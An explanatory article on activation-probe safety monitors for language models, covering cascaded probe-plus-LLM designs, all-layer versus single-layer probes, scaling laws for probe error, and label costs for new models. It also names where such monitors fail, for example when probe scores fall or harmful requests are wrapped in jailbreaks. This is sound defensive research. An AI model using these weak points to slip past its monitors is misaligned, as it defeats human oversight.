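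Google's probe also works with a language model, but defers to it only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Deferring about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

If a new model's activations raise the probe's scores, Anthropic's system will run more second checks, which mainly costs money. The probe's score also counts toward the final score, so a rise of 1 adds 0.55 to the total and can cause refusals. In Google's design, the same rise can push a harmless prompt past the upper threshold, where no language model checks it. A fall in scores is dangerous in both designs, because a harmful request with a low enough probe score never reaches the second stage.

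### All layers against one layer

Wu and Wei compared an Anthropic-style all-layer probe with their last-token probe, which reads one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584. In the 72B model, they have 655,360 and 8,192, respectively.

The all-layer probe is larger and needs more labels before it outperforms the last-token probe. In telling true statements from false ones, the last-token probe did better in every Qwen2.5 model when labels were scarce. With 32 labels, its AUROC was up to 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models.

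This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers, because the all-layer probe also reads every token. Wu and Wei separately tested a probe that reads one layer but learns how to weight the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, its error was 0.025 to 0.046 lower than the last-token probe's in three Qwen2.5 models. Some of the all-layer probe's advantage may therefore come from reading more tokens.

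Bakker and Louizos ran a cleaner test, comparing a probe on a layer at 80% depth with a probe on all layers joined. Both probes read the same tokens and learned from the same labels. They used the six chat models from their quiz and safety tests and trained each probe on about 470 to 600 examples.

| Task | Type of probe | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: SciQ | Linear | 0.992 | 0.992 |
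| Quiz: MMLU | Linear | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Quiz: TruthfulQA | Linear | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Unsafe replies: BeaverTails | Linear | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Unsafe replies: Toxic-chat | Linear | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unsafe replies: BeaverTails | Neural network | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Unsafe replies: Toxic-chat | Neural network | 0.835 | 0.729 |

For linear probes, the extra layers made almost no difference. They helped mainly when compared with a single early layer, so reading every layer protects a developer against choosing a bad layer but otherwise adds little.

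A linear probe on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 weights, yet it did not overfit 600 examples, in large part because training penalizes large weights. With the usual squared penalty, the best weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so with 600 examples it can vary in at most 600 independent ways, whether the probe reads one layer or 32. A stronger penalty also helped a little. On MMLU, the all-layer AUROC rose from 0.945 with the weakest penalty tested to 0.952 with the strongest.

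The neural networks have 64 hidden units, so the first stage of an all-layer version has over eight million weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 7% of the BeaverTails prompts, which leaves at most about 40 unsafe training examples per model. Overfitting probably explains the poor scores, although Bakker and Louizos did not test whether different regularisation would fix them.

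Anthropic's test found a clear benefit from reading more layers, but this one did not. Anthropic probably had far more training data, and it counted missed attacks at a threshold that flags only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, a difference too small to change the AUROC can still matter. A developer with a few hundred labeled examples has little reason to expect the same gain.

### Learning which layers to weight

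A smaller probe can still use every layer if it learns one weight per layer. It scores a mixture of the activations,

w·(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_L h_L) + b,

where the layer weights a₁ to a_L are positive and add up to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 4,096 + 32 = 4,128 weights, plus the offset, instead of 131,072. The drawback is that every layer has to share the direction w. Henry found that a concept's direction often turns a long way between layers, so a mixture of distant layers could blur the signal.

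Another option is to train a separate probe at each layer and then learn a weight for each probe's score. Each layer keeps its own direction, and the last step fits only 32 weights, one per layer. That step should use examples that the probes were not trained on, or it will give too much weight to the layers whose probes overfit most.

Bakker and Louizos cite several methods that combine layers, including one from Nordby and colleagues, who report a benefit from combining probes at several depths. They also describe ACT-ViT, which passes activations from many layers and tokens through a linear adapter for each language model, then into a neural network that the models share. A new model needs a new adapter, but the rest of the detector can stay the same.

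This alone doesn't make an all-layer probe portable, because the length of the joined vector still depends on the model's width and number of layers.

### How error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei trained both their probes on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to a million labels. Error is again 1 − AUROC, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

Their first law gives the error that remains when labels are plentiful. For the all-layer probe on true and false statements in Qwen2.5, it is

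E(N) = 0.15 N^−0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by 0.86.

The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N), with B = 3,400.

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N). The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach its halfway point.

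For a model with 32 billion parameters, the first law gives 0.15 × 32^−0.22 = 0.070. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 5,660 and the fraction is 3,400/9,060, or 0.375. The predicted error is therefore 0.070 + 0.430 × 0.375 = 0.23. With 10,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.057 and the predicted error falls to 0.09.

The law is much more accurate for an error of 0.10 than for an error of 0.20. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 9,900 labels to reach 0.10, close to the 8,000 that the law implies. But it needed 4,700 to reach 0.20, when the law implies only 1,400. A developer who relied on the law to build a quick, rough monitor would have collected less than a third of the necessary labels.

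With so few labels, the last-token probe is the better choice anyway. Its error follows a more gradual curve, in which Wu and Wei raise B and D√N to the power 0.61 and B is about 300. For the 32B model, the two laws give roughly these errors:

| Labels | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Wu and Wei predicted from the smaller models that the curves would cross at 9,300 labels in the 32B model, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across all six tasks, in the three families with at least four model sizes (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4), using the laws to choose a probe gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of 200 random cases. Using a fixed rule of switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels did so in 68%.

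### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested the laws as a planning tool by fitting them on at least three smaller models of a family and predicting the error for the next size up. At the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Over whole learning curves, only 47% were within 0.02.

An error of 0.02 is large for a good probe, since it is more than a quarter of the 0.07 predicted for the 32B model. On a stricter test, 72% of the predictions for plentiful labels were within 25% of the measured error, compared with 49% for predictions that reused the previous model's error. The laws therefore add information, but they are more useful for setting a budget than for approving a monitor.

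The constants also differ between families, as the all-layer results for true and false statements show.

| Family | Error after doubling model size | B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | × 0.76 | 404 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 | × 0.79 | 1,252 | 440 |
| Ministral 3 | × 0.93 | 1,449 | 510 |
| OLMo-3 | × 0.89 | 2,848 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | × 0.86 | 3,427 | 1,200 |

Even a new generation from the same developer can need new constants. Using the Qwen2.5 value of B for Qwen3.5 would overestimate the number of labels needed to get halfway by a factor of more than eight. Refitting the constants takes several models. In Qwen2.5, the size exponent became stable only with about four models spanning a tenfold range of sizes, and one pair of neighbouring models even implied that error rises with size.

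Wu and Wei fitted their main laws on base models, but most monitors run on chat models. When they applied the last-token law for base Qwen2.5 models to the instruction-tuned versions, it overestimated the error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. A budget based on base models may therefore be too high.

### What a new probe costs

The number of labels needed depends even more on what the monitor has to detect. This table shows how many labels an all-layer probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90 in three Qwen2.5 models. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

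| Task | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 920 | 350 | 120 |
| Agreement with a user's false claim | 3,000 | 1,100 | 780 |
| Harmful instructions in an agent's data | 8,200 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| True and false statements | – | 9,900 | 2,900 |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | – | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations of a given policy clause | 220,000 | 110,000 | 88,000 |

Wu and Wei made these tasks deliberately hard by building them from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe gains little from the general topic or style. On public datasets, a probe can seem to need far fewer labels. On 7 of 14 such sets, an all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. But a classifier given only the words scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14, so some of those probes may have learned little more than vocabulary.

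Wu and Wei assume that each new model needs new labels, but they used the same labelled texts for every model they tested. Labels that describe the text, as these do, can be reused for a new model, so the numbers in the table apply mostly to the first monitor.

Anthropic's training data seems to allow the same reuse. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations, with labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Using more than about a quarter of the conversations did not improve the probe. Labels from the original data pipeline worked about as well, and neither kind of label required people to judge each conversation again.

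Training a probe takes little enough compute to repeat several times on each new model. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes from many random starting points and used validation data to choose among them. This improved test results as well, especially for nonlinear probes. But a well-trained probe can fail as part of a larger system. During Anthropic's tests, software bugs let harmful requests through, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system and having people attack it regularly.
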